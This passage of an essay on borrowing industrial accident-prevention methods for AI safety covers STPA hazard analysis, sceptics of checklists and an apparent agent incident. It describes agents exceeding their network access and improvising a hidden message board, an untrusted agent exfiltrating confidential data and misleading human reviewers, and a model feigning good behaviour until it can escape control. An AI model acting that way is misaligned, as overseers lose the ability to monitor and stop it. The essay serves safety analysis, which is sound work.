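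One example is an American healthcare algorithm with a flaw that people found without needing a new science of AI. The algorithm chose patients for extra care by using past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Its developers were worried about bias, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

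This argument also applies to much of the July attack, including the scattered alerts, excessive network access and confusion over when to stop a test. It is less convincing about the agents because, unlike a cracked diode, they can look for a way around a repair. Computer security specialists have long dealt with human opponents who do this, so their methods may transfer better than those used in refineries.

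Some sceptics expect AI companies to copy safety procedures from other industries without becoming safer. Checklists work in aviation because pilots repeat well-understood tasks and can practise emergencies in simulators. AI researchers keep doing new things and often cannot simulate the failures that worry them. If managers impose a burdensome procedure that does not fit the work, staff will skip parts of it, nothing bad will happen at first, and skipping will become normal.

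The Nimrod's safety case and the falsely completed checklist at Texas City support this prediction. The experiments on devil's advocates that Kroll and colleagues cite also support it, because appointing someone to disagree had little effect if the others knew it was an exercise. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still could not agree on how dependable software built to IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, would be.

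The sceptics' objection is strongest against detailed procedures for research. It is weaker against protected reporting or a junior employee's right to stop a test, because neither requires anyone to know the hazard in advance. Kroll and colleagues add the condition that the organisation has to agree beforehand to treat such a warning as decisive, so that the employee doesn't have to win the argument each time.

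After past disasters, investigators could work out what had happened, and governments and companies survived to change the rules. Barkett and colleagues warn that a sufficiently large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it. In that case, accident boards, lawsuits and compensation would come too late, and safety would depend on containment and on rules that require permission in advance.

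The comparison with industrial accidents depends heavily on whether smaller failures of the same kind would come before the largest one. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some dangerous behaviour appears early. But a model with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed. Past accidents cannot settle the question, because people can only study disasters that someone survived. The possibility of a disaster without warning is a good reason to pay for precautions before an accident shows they are needed, but near misses should still be taken seriously.

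### A borrowed method tried on AI

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's theory of accidents, is a method for finding hazards before anything goes wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI company that lets an agent help with confidential research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy.

The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. The analyst then draws a diagram of what managers, staff and software each control and what feedback they each get. For every action in the diagram, such as shutting down the agent, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action did not happen, happened when it should not, happened at the wrong time, or lasted too long or too briefly. Finally, the analyst looks for what might cause each of these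 failures.

Mylius started with 18 hazards and followed one, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company. Some causes were technical, such as a safeguard that failed without anyone checking that it had worked. Others were human or organisational. The agent might persuade a human reviewer that its work was harmless. Staff might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because managers wanted the research finished and security staff lacked the authority to insist. Researchers had already published a sketch of a safety case for the same situation, which they had not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius's analysis identified several causes that the sketch had not made explicit.

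OpenAI decided to let a hacking test continue after the June alert. Whatever the reason, that decision makes a delayed shutdown a realistic concern. But Mylius analyzed only agents already in use inside the company, whereas the July attack came from a test.

The exercise is only a demonstration, because Mylius worked from a published scenario rather than a real company's systems. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The best practical evidence comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, although causes are easier to identify after an incident.

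STPA suits AI better than many older methods because it needs no failure rates and no explanation of how the model works internally, but it needs an accurate diagram of the system. OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board they had improvised, and a diagram based on the company's design would have shown no link between them. An analyst would have had to ask what else the agents could do with their access, and ask again whenever that access changed.

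Mylius recommends that developers start with one or two people, who could learn the method in a few weeks if they already work in system safety. A developer could pilot the method on the environment where it tests models for hacking ability, give the resulting list of hazards to an outside body, and check how many of its later incidents involved hazards on the list.
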